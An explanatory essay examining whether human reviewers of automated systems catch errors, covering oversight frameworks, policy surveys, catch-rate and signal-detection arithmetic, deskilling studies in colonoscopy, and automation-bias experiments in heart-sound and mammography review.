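# Does human review of automated systems work when reviewers lack time, tools or authority?

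## What makes human oversight nominal rather than effective?

Organisations that use software to score, flag, translate or decide often have a person check the output before it takes effect. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, and the person checking is the reviewer, whatever their job title. Some reviewers are unable to catch the software's mistakes, even though most people would assume that is why they are there.

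Police officers who search airline passengers are one example of nominal oversight. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes software that combines airlines' booking data with social media data to estimate how likely each traveller is to belong to a group of criminals. The officer at the border gets the result and may, in theory, ignore it. But Frontex, the European Union's border agency, says guards take an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That figure is for ordinary border checks, and Wagner doubts that anyone gets much longer to assess a computer's suggestion. From conversations with people who know the work, he concludes that officers are very unlikely to ignore a lead, partly because police forces use each search to test whether the system is picking the right people. He gives no count of searches, so this is thin evidence of how often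 officers follow the software's suggestions. The officer formally makes the decision and is personally liable for mistakes, but has only seconds to weigh a statistical score.

Human oversight is nominal when a review takes place but has little chance of changing a wrong outcome. It is effective when the reviewer finds and corrects enough of the system's errors to improve outcomes. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the nominal kind "fictional human oversight" and attribute it to a lack of time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. The paper is a perspective article with no new data, but its list is useful because any one of these gaps can be enough to make oversight nominal. For example, a reviewer with full authority but no time to check outputs will approve wrong ones, as will a reviewer who has time but no authority to reject them.

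### Before, during or after the decision

Whether oversight is effective depends largely on when the reviewer is involved. Under prior approval, the strict sense of "human in the loop", the system cannot act until the reviewer agrees, but reviewers may come to agree by reflex.

Under monitoring, the system acts by itself and a person has the power to stop it, as the driver of a partly self-driving car does. Wagner cites research in which drivers typically needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is far too long in most emergencies. People who monitor a system also depend on their instruments. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where the staff had the authority to intervene and uncovered the reactor core when they did. Their instruments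 showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core.

Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that review triggered by complaints relies on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or the means to ask for it. If one wrongly treated person in ten complains, even a perfect reviewer fixes only a tenth of the errors. Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar problem with MIDAS, a system that flagged benefit claimants for fraud. MIDAS sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor. When no answer came, it began to take money from their tax refunds and wages without any human having looked at the case.

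### What the person is there to do

Catching errors is only one reason to put a person in the loop. Crootof and colleagues, who are legal scholars, list nine roles that person can serve. They say the list is illustrative and that one person often fills several roles at once.

| Role | What the person is there for |
| --- | --- |
| Corrective | To fix outputs that are factually wrong, unsuited to the particular case, or biased |
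| Resilience | To take over, or shut the system down, when it malfunctions |
| Justificatory | To give reasons that the people affected can accept or contest |
| Dignitary | To spare people the experience of being handled as data |
| Accountability | To carry legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | To slow the system down |
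| Warm body | To keep a job for a human |
| Interface | To link the system to its users |

A person can fail badly in one of these roles and do well in another. If regulators required a human to approve every high-frequency trade, the approvals would slow the market even if nobody ever refused one, so the reviewers would add friction without correcting anything. A stand-in only has to be present to succeed. A clerk who quietly repairs a wrong benefit decision corrects an error but gives the claimant no reasons. Warm-body roles can even work against correction, since, as Crootof and colleagues note, protecting doctors' jobs is bad for patients if the protected doctors injure more of them.

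They complain that policymakers seldom say which role the human reviewer is meant to play, so nobody can tell whether the person is doing the job. The corrective role, and error correction in particular, matters most for judging whether review works, and its successes and failures are the easiest to count. Correction also includes adjusting an output to fit an individual case. A risk calculator that assumes blood transfusions are available may be right for nearly every patient but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A doctor who adjusts for this is correcting the output just as much as one who spots a typing error.

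Organisations expect people to be good at overseeing machines partly because of a list that Paul Fitts drew up in 1951, when writing on air traffic control, of what humans and machines each do better. The list gave repetitive, routine work to machines and left improvisation and judgment to humans. Crootof and colleagues call dividing work this way a trap. Once the machine does the routine part, the human has a new job, often hours of watching for rare faults, and people are known to be bad at sustained vigilance. The skills reviewers would need to step in also fade with disuse.

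### Rubber stamps and human faces

Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include a person only as a rubber stamp. He proposes seven factors to consider when deciding whether a system is quasi-automated.

- How much time the reviewer has for the task.
- How well qualified the reviewer is to do it.
- How much legal liability falls on the reviewer when something goes wrong. More liability points towards quasi-automation.
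- How much support, including psychological support, the reviewer gets to keep the work up.
- How far the reviewer has to adapt to the system, when the system should serve the reviewer.
- Whether the reviewer has all the relevant information.
- Whether the reviewer has the authority to change the decision, and regularly does so.

Facebook's outsourced content moderation, as Wagner described it in 2019, does poorly on most of these criteria. Low-paid workers in the Philippines dealt with thousands of items a day. At 2,000 items in an eight-hour shift, a moderator has about 14 seconds for each. The jobs did not attract people with legal training. An algorithm chose which complaints reached the moderators, and another checked their answers for consistency.

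Wagner's criteria are indicators without thresholds, so they can classify clear cases but not intermediate ones. Unlike the other criteria, liability does not affect whether a reviewer can spot an error. Wagner includes it because heavy liability suggests that the organisation wanted someone to take the blame.

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, consider the problem from the perspective of the person affected. They distinguish whether a human appears to be in the loop from whether one actually is, which gives four combinations.

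| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human appears to be | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| No human appears to be | Faux automation | Full automation |

Human oversight is nominal when the person involved has no influence over the outcome. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call such a person "ornamental". Their example is the clerk at a motor vehicle office who explains that the insurance card must be on paper, with no exceptions. The applicant sees a human face and supposes that a good argument might help, but the clerk cannot override the rule. This is a form of skeuomorphic humanity, a term that usually means a machine that passes for a person, such as a fluent chatbot. A skeuomorph is a design feature kept from an older version of a thing after it has lost its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. Faux automation is the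 opposite case, in which people do work that is presented as automated. For example, the expenses app Expensify advertised "smart" scanning while hired workers typed up the receipts.

On this account, a purely nominal reviewer is not in the loop, because being in the loop requires some meaningful influence over particular cases. The harm is that people misjudge their chances of contesting a decision, and the public cannot properly debate whether it wants the decision automated. The table fits the moderators less well. They could keep or remove any post in front of them, which looks like real influence, but they had almost no time to use it well. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues' test is mainly about authority, so Wagner's list is needed to identify other problems, such as a lack of time.

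### What policies ask for

Governments have mostly written human oversight into their rules without settling these questions. Green collected 41 documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. He looked for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, followed up academic articles and news stories, and searched documents from the vendors and agencies behind two controversial kinds of American risk assessment. One kind is used in criminal justice, and the other is a tool that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, choose which families to investigate. He then sorted the documents by the main principle each stresses.

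| Principle | Laws and bills | Policy guidance | Risk assessment documents | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Stress human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

The best-known restriction on "solely" automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. Read literally, such a rule stops applying as soon as any human takes part, however superficially, so regulators and courts have responded with tests of whether the involvement is real. Twelve of the policies in this group (Green counts 20 in one place and 19 in another) also let people demand a human review after a solely automated decision.

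Most of the documents that stress discretion come from the developers and operators of risk assessments, and from courts that accepted their use. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, wrote that staff should override the tool's scores "as appropriate". Permission to override is easy to grant, but it doesn't give staff the time or information to do it well.

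Policies that require "meaningful" input come closest to Wagner's criteria. Green identifies three elements in them: the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree, understands how the algorithm works, and weighs all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm. None of the seven policies defines "meaningful" precisely. Green searched only for documents that discuss human oversight, so his totals don't measure how common such requirements are among AI policies in general. In the policies he found, lawmakers usually required a human to be present without specifying how the human must perform. Green also argues that such policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

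### Counting what the reviewer does

The error rate is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer finds and corrects. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, rightly or wrongly. A false override occurs when the reviewer changes a correct output to a wrong one.

Suppose that a system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong. One reviewer changes 60 outputs, correcting 40 errors but making 20 correct outputs wrong. Her catch rate is 80%, and 30 outputs are wrong after her review. A colleague also changes 60, but corrects only 10 errors and makes 50 correct outputs wrong, which leaves 90 wrong. Both reviewers have an override rate of 6%, so that rate alone doesn't show whether review reduces errors or adds them.

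A careful reviewer will rarely disagree with a system that is nearly always right, which is a problem for the last of Wagner's criteria, because it treats rare disagreement as a sign of a rubber stamp. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly note that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be ceremonial. The share of errors that reviewers catch would distinguish the two, but an organisation seldom knows it because missed errors go unrecorded. One remedy is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, and count how many the reviewer finds.

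According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of fraud findings by Michigan's MIDAS system were wrong when no human took part, and 44% were wrong when a human had reviewed them. These figures don't show what share of the errors reviewers caught, because we don't know how many of the flags they received were wrong. If 93% were wrong and the reviewers kept every correct flag, they must have rejected about 94% of the false ones. If only 44% were wrong to begin with and the reviewers approved everything, they caught none.

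One reason for a low catch rate is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it (a commission error) or to miss what the system did not flag (an omission error). A border officer would make a commission error by searching a traveller whose papers plainly contradict the alert, and an omission error by letting a suspicious traveller through because no alert appeared. Green cites Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray's observation of London police using live facial recognition, in which officers judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

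### Translation as a test case

Human review is unusually easy to study in machine translation, where post-editors correct the software's output instead of translating from scratch. A post-editor sees the original and the machine's version side by side and can change any word, so lack of authority is seldom the obstacle. A second translator can then check the result and count the missed errors.

How much a post-editor should correct in a machine translation depends on what the client commissioned. Full post-editing aims for a text comparable to a human translation, according to the trade explainer *ISO 18587*. Light post-editing aims for a text that readers can understand, and leaves clumsy phrasing alone. The catch rate for a light edit therefore counts missed errors such as a wrong dose or a missing "not", but not clumsy sentences.

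The international standard ISO 18587:2017 sets requirements for the process of full human post-editing of machine translation and for post-editors' competences (ISO, 2017). The translation company Ciklopea, in its explainer *Post-Editing of Machine Translation Output (ISO 18587:2017)*, describes the standard as also covering light post-editing, but ISO's scope statement mentions only full post-editing. In Wagner's terms, a competence requirement deals with qualification, but a fully qualified post-editor can still have too many words to get through before the deadline. ISO has listed the standard as due for revision since October 2023.

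## What must hold for a reviewer to improve on the system's output?

A qualified post-editor with an impossible deadline has the skill to review but not the time. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a team from computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, try to list everything a reviewer needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

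- Causal power: the reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough to tell that something is wrong and what would put it right.
- Self-control: the reviewer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk, and weighs it sensibly against other interests.

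A reviewer without authority lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options" as causal power, because they look like ways to intervene but change nothing. Examples are a broken stop button or a workplace where nobody acts on the reviewer's objections. Poor tools can reduce causal power if the software has no way to correct an output, or epistemic access if it gives the reviewer too little information to judge the output. A lack of time mostly reduces epistemic access. Wagner's border officer, for example, can't find out much in a few seconds about why the computer flagged someone. In extreme cases, a lack of time also removes causal power, such as when the reviewer has only a split second to overwrite an output.

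A reviewer with time, tools and authority may still lack the self-control or intentions needed to improve on the system's output. Monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A personnel manager who must both guard against unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates has a conflict whenever the fair choice looks like the weaker candidate. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that requiring a report after each override could backfire, because a reviewer who can't think of a good explanation may let a wrong output stand.

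Sterz and colleagues argue that moral responsibility also requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so a reviewer who could not have known about an error, or could not have stopped it, is not morally responsible for it. People seem to judge their own responsibility in a similar way. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

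Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions, but deliberately leave these words open because different systems call for different amounts of each. We can use these conditions to explain why a reviewer failed, but not to decide whether a particular reviewer is good enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. For errors, this can be worked out with arithmetic.

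### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let p be the system's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the false override rate, here meaning the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. Out of N outputs, N·p are wrong, and the reviewer corrects N·p·c of them. The other N·(1−p) are right, and the reviewer spoils N·(1−p)·f of those. Review lowers the number of errors only if it corrects more than it spoils:

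p·c > (1−p)·f

If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, p is 5%. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 2% corrects 30 errors and adds 19 by overriding correct outputs, which leaves 39. If the catch rate is only 30%, the reviewer corrects 15 errors and still adds 19, which leaves 54, four more than with no review.

Dividing both sides by p·f gives c/f > (1−p)/p, so the more accurate the system, the higher the reviewer's catch rate must be relative to the false override rate. At an error rate of 5%, the catch rate must be more than 19 times the false override rate. At 1%, it must be more than 99 times the false override rate. With that 1% error rate, a reviewer who caught every error but spoiled 2% of the correct outputs would turn 10 errors per thousand outputs into about 20.

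One solution is to send the reviewer only the outputs most likely to be wrong, which Sterz and colleagues list among the design features that can help. Suppose software picks out 100 of the 1,000 outputs, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The weaker reviewer, who made things worse by checking everything, now corrects 9 errors and spoils one or two correct outputs. About 42 errors remain, and the reviewer has checked only a tenth of the outputs. The gain depends on how well the software picks, since the reviewer never sees the other 20 errors.

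The inequality treats every error as equally bad, which they rarely are. Missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. If M is the cost of a missed error, V the cost of a false override and k the cost of checking one output, review is worth having when

p·c·M > (1−p)·f·V + k

Suppose a missed error costs $200 and a false override $100. The weaker reviewer, checking all 1,000 outputs, prevents $3,000 of damage and causes $1,900. Review then does more good than harm, even though it increases the number of errors. The net gain is $1.10 per output, which pays for just over two minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. The stronger reviewer's net gain is $4.10 per output, which pays for about eight minutes. An organisation could save money by shortening reviews, but the catch rate would probably fall too.

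Some errors also do more harm than others. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors may be catching the spelling mistakes and missing the wrong doses, in which case the missed errors are far more harmful on average than the caught ones.

Improving on the unaided system is also a fairly modest standard. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things oversight can achieve, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", which at its fullest means that human and machine together outperform either alone. If the stronger reviewer could do the same 1,000 cases from scratch with only 30 mistakes, the 39 errors left after review would be fewer than the machine makes alone but more than the reviewer would.

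### Telling errors apart and deciding when to object

It is hard for a reviewer to raise the catch rate without also raising the false override rate. Signal detection theory explains this by separating how well a person can tell two things apart from how much evidence the person wants before acting.

We can model a reviewer as giving each output a score for how suspicious it looks. Wrong outputs score higher on average, but the scores overlap because some errors look plausible and some correct outputs look odd. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average scores of wrong and correct outputs, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread). The threshold is the score above which the reviewer objects. Lowering it catches more errors but also makes the reviewer object to more correct outputs. To catch more errors while objecting to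 fewer correct outputs, the reviewer needs higher sensitivity.

If d′ is zero, the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The catch rate then can't exceed the false override rate, so by the inequality the reviewer helps only when the system is wrong more than half the time.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to human review, where the signal is an error in the system's output. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can detect errors. Response bias, their term for where the threshold lies, is the tendency to report an error given the evidence the reviewer perceives. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, but somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say which outputs are unfair. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a shortlist of job applicants is unfair even if neither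 has overlooked anything.

If the suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, the two example reviewers have the same threshold, since both object to 2% of correct outputs. They differ in sensitivity, with a d′ of about 2.3 for the stronger reviewer and 1.5 for the weaker. Neither uses the threshold that leaves the fewest errors.

| Reviewer | Threshold | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors left per 1,000 |
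| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger (d′ ≈ 2.3) | As in the example | 60% | 2% | 39 |
| Stronger (d′ ≈ 2.3) | Best possible | 45% | 0.8% | 35 |
| Weaker (d′ ≈ 1.5) | As in the example | 30% | 2% | 54 |
| Weaker (d′ ≈ 1.5) | Best possible | 12% | 0.4% | 47 |

Both reviewers do better by objecting less often. The weaker one goes from making the output worse to improving it slightly, while catching only about one error in eight. So a low catch rate is not always a sign of laziness or automation bias, and an organisation that plants errors to test its reviewers also needs to count how many correct outputs they make wrong.

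The best threshold for objecting to an output depends on how common errors are, how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets this out for people who work with autonomous weapon systems and must distinguish legitimate targets from everything else. If 5% of outputs are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the reviewer should object to an output only if the level of suspicion it raises is at least 19 times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones, because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as overriding a correct output, the figure drops to 1.9 and the reviewer should object far more readily. In practice, few reviewers know the error rate or the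 harms well enough to calculate this threshold.

Leaning towards a system's suggestion is automation bias only when the reviewer leans further than the system's reliability justifies. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) considers a person who decides, with the help of an automated classifier, whether a signal is present. The best policy is to require less evidence of a signal when the classifier has raised an alarm and more when it hasn't.

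Low sensitivity and a high threshold for objecting call for different remedies. A reviewer who can't see errors needs better information or training, but training won't do much for one who sees them and keeps quiet, who may instead need protection from the consequences of objecting. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations of human–AI teams usually record accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, and that neither measure shows whether the interface's design has shifted the threshold.

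### What an objection can change

Even a reviewer who spots every error can intervene only in the ways the organisation provides. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies these ways using ideas from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a machine can solve.

Chiodo and colleagues start from an "oracle machine", an imaginary computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. In their version, the human is the oracle. Their analysis depends on how many "real queries" the machine makes, meaning questions whose answers affect which outputs are possible. A question whose answer the machine ignores is not a real query, much as a disconnected stop button is a pseudo-option. The human can also write an emergency stop symbol, which halts the machine without any output,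 but they don't count the ability to stop as a real query.

| Arrangement | Real queries | What the human can change | Example: planning a car journey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial monitoring | None | Whether the process finishes | Accept or reject one route |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The final answer | Choose among several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The steps that lead to the answer, as well as the answer | Help decide where and when to travel, then the stops and the type of route |

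Each arrangement has a mathematical counterpart. Under trivial monitoring, the machine computes a "total function", which gives an output for every input, and the human has no influence on that output. Endpoint action is a "many-one reduction", in which the machine turns the original problem into a single question and the human's reply is the final answer. Involved interaction is a "Turing reduction", in which the machine can query the human repeatedly and use each reply to determine its next step.

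A reviewer's role affects what counts as catching an error. A monitor who blocks a wrong benefit decision stops it from taking effect, but the claimant still doesn't have a correct one until somebody else redoes the case. A final approver can supply the right answer, but must be able to work it out, which is harder than noticing that the machine's answer looks wrong. The approver also sees only the end of the calculation. If the system disregarded a claimant's rent at an early stage, a closely involved caseworker could correct that before the rest of the calculation depended on it, while a final approver may see only a plausible amount.

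Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because it lets a given person help with the most problems and reveals more of what the machine is doing. This is a theoretical result about what an arrangement makes possible, and they don't measure how often reviewers catch errors. They acknowledge that people don't behave like oracles. For example, a machine could in principle replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of every combination of answers, but that list would have over a million entries. Long interactions also cause fatigue, let small biases accumulate and make it hard to tell afterwards whose input caused a failure. A person may also answer many questions without changing the result much.

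Chiodo and colleagues' main example of failed monitoring is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and the safety driver had nothing to do. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and the driver got the first warning only 0.2 seconds before the collision. The driver had been looking down since about six seconds before impact. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring, meaning that the human can only let the process run or stop it. That label is a bit of a stretch, since the driver could also brake and steer. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had causal power (she could change what the car did) almost until the end. But she didn't know about the danger, and 19 uneventful minutes had made it hard to keep watching the road.

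### Why a better system can get a worse reviewer

A reviewer's catch rate can fall because the system improves. Checking an output takes effort, which benefits the reviewer only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the same number of outputs contains one-fifth as many errors, so finding each one would have to be worth five times as much to the reviewer to justify the same effort per output.

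*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation deciding whether a human or an AI has the final say. The AI's choices may be closer to what the organisation wants, but the organisation may need the human to put effort into learning which option is best. The model implies that an organisation that wants this effort should be more willing to give the human the final say. It should also invest less in making the AI reliable, and may even prefer a biased AI. An account from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares the danger of losing the human's effort to falling asleep at the wheel.

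Deliberately using a worse system could leave fewer errors if a better one would lead the reviewer to stop checking. In the earlier example, the system has a 5% error rate, and an attentive reviewer catches 60% of errors but spoils 2% of correct outputs, which leaves 39 errors per thousand. If the organisation improves the system to a 4% error rate and the reviewer stops checking, 40 errors remain, which is slightly worse. At a 3% error rate, only 30 would remain even without checking. The argument therefore applies when the improvement removes fewer errors than the reviewer did on balance.

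Athey and colleagues' paper is theoretical, so it shows that ordinary incentives can produce the effect but doesn't measure how large the effect is in any workplace. The effect does fit what psychologists have observed about automation. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because people can rationally turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the result may be what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call "learned carelessness". But reviewers won't necessarily respond this way. Some care about the work regardless of how often they find an error, and an employer can strengthen the incentive to check by planting errors and rewarding those who find them.

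### Does automation wear away the reviewer's skill?

Trying harder may not help a reviewer who has lost the skill to check the system's output. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice that its supervisors need. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the same reasoning to office work. Checking requires expertise, which comes from practice that the system has taken over. In the paper's example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts without writing any may gradually lose the ability to sense when someone has strategically left out a clause.

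In the arithmetic, the lawyer's sensitivity falls each year. The argument also implies that newcomers should do worst, because they never did the work by hand. An organisation might not notice the problem until its experienced staff had retired.

The best-known attempt to measure a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using software to point out possible growths in late 2021. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. They compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months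 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding one were about 31% lower after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. If the software caused this, then within a few months it made experienced doctors miss growths they would previously have found.

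The software may not have caused the fall, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to it and other changes that winter could explain the result. Poland's bowel cancer screening programme stopped temporarily on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% found before it arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Either a decline in the doctors' own performance or a change in the patients could explain this lower rate.

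The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, as would be expected if their earlier figures had been unusually high by chance. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were hurrying through a longer list of patients. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more worrying kind) found per examination stayed almost the same.

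The study is also an imperfect test of Bainbridge's argument, because these doctors kept practising. They performed every colonoscopy themselves, and did nearly half of those in the second period without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the problem is one of effort or attention, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

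A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a modest decline or a slight improvement remains possible. A fall in the odds as large as the Polish estimate of 31% lies outside that interval, but the Polish study counted adenomas, and not every polyp is an adenoma. The Norwegian trial was planned in advance and included a period after the software was removed, but all the doctors went through the phases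 in the same order, so changes over time could have hidden an effect.

The evidence on newcomers doesn't support the most pessimistic version of the argument either. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found more polyps while they had the software, and did no worse after losing it than they had at the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of six endoscopists, reports that doctors who trained with detection software performed better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. Both groups were small, and trainees who steer the camera while software points things out are still practising. None of the colonoscopy studies tested the harder case of the lawyer who only reads drafts.

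## How often do reviewers accept wrong output in controlled experiments?

Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch errors by giving people a task they know how to do, letting them reject any suggestion, and making some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. Participants generally have reasonable time and aren't punished for disagreeing, so the results give a baseline for review under fairly good conditions. In the main medical experiments, participants failed to correct between a third and four-fifths of the wrong suggestions. In the administrative experiments, participants disagreed with the system much more often, but not especially when it was wrong.

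### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an unusually direct test, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI that the researchers made less accurate in steps. The AI was right 90% of the time at first, then 60%, then 50%, and in the last block it was always wrong. In that block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched what the doctors heard and saw, which should have given the doctors another reason to be suspicious.

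The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% in the last block, where every AI suggestion was wrong, so they caught the error about 58% of the time. The share of the remaining 42% that the AI caused depends on how accurately these doctors classify heart sounds unaided.

The 81% is less impressive than it looks, because the AI alone was right 90% of the time. It made 10 errors per 100 recordings, and there were 19 after the doctors' review. The doctors must have changed at least nine correct answers per hundred to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of the AI's errors. Their review made the good system's results worse, though it improved the useless system's, as we would expect from the earlier arithmetic.

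Reviewers can also catch single errors without realising that the system has broken. Only six of the doctors (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Many must have rejected suggestions without concluding anything about the system. A doctor who hasn't noticed the fault has no reason to report it or stop using the software.

Some of the doctors had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and people often propose it to reduce automation bias. The experiment found no sign that it helped. In the last block, the doctors who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Only 48 people were divided between the conditions, so chance may explain some of that gap.

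Two earlier experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had a different result. Participants judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgment. The experiments imitated RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see its prediction first, then press a button to confirm or modify it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although its positive predictions are right only 18% of the time. Much of that agreement may be with negative predictions that were correct. Judging first may stop a wrong answer from anchoring people in some tasks, but the heart sound result means an organisation can't assume it will.

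The heart sound study tested a single skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Few real systems go from good to useless as abruptly as the one in the study, but a slow decline would probably be even harder to notice. The researchers call their findings initial evidence.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology

Doctors accepted wrong suggestions long before current AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites work from 2004 by Alberdi and colleagues, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. It also cites a 2003 study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), in which physicians were more accurate with correct advice than they were unaided, but much less accurate with wrong advice.

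In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The last column of this table applies the measured rates to those 40 mammograms. The supposed AI alone would have left 12 errors.

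| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Errors left in 40 mammograms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 15 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | About 14 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | About 11.5 |

The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to Inside Precision Medicine, caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced group. But they also rated nearly a fifth of the correctly labelled mammograms wrongly, which cancelled almost all of the gain from the errors they caught. The other two groups ended up with more errors than the supposed AI had made. Wrong suggestions that were too high swayed the inexperienced radiologists most, and in a clinic such a mistake sends healthy women for further tests.

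A radiologist who chose a wrong BI-RADS category may have rejected the system's wrong suggestion and picked a different wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated and that 12 errors in 40 is a high error rate. The experiment therefore measures how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from an AI, and its percentages don't apply to a particular product in a clinic. The correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, although a good system would do the same.

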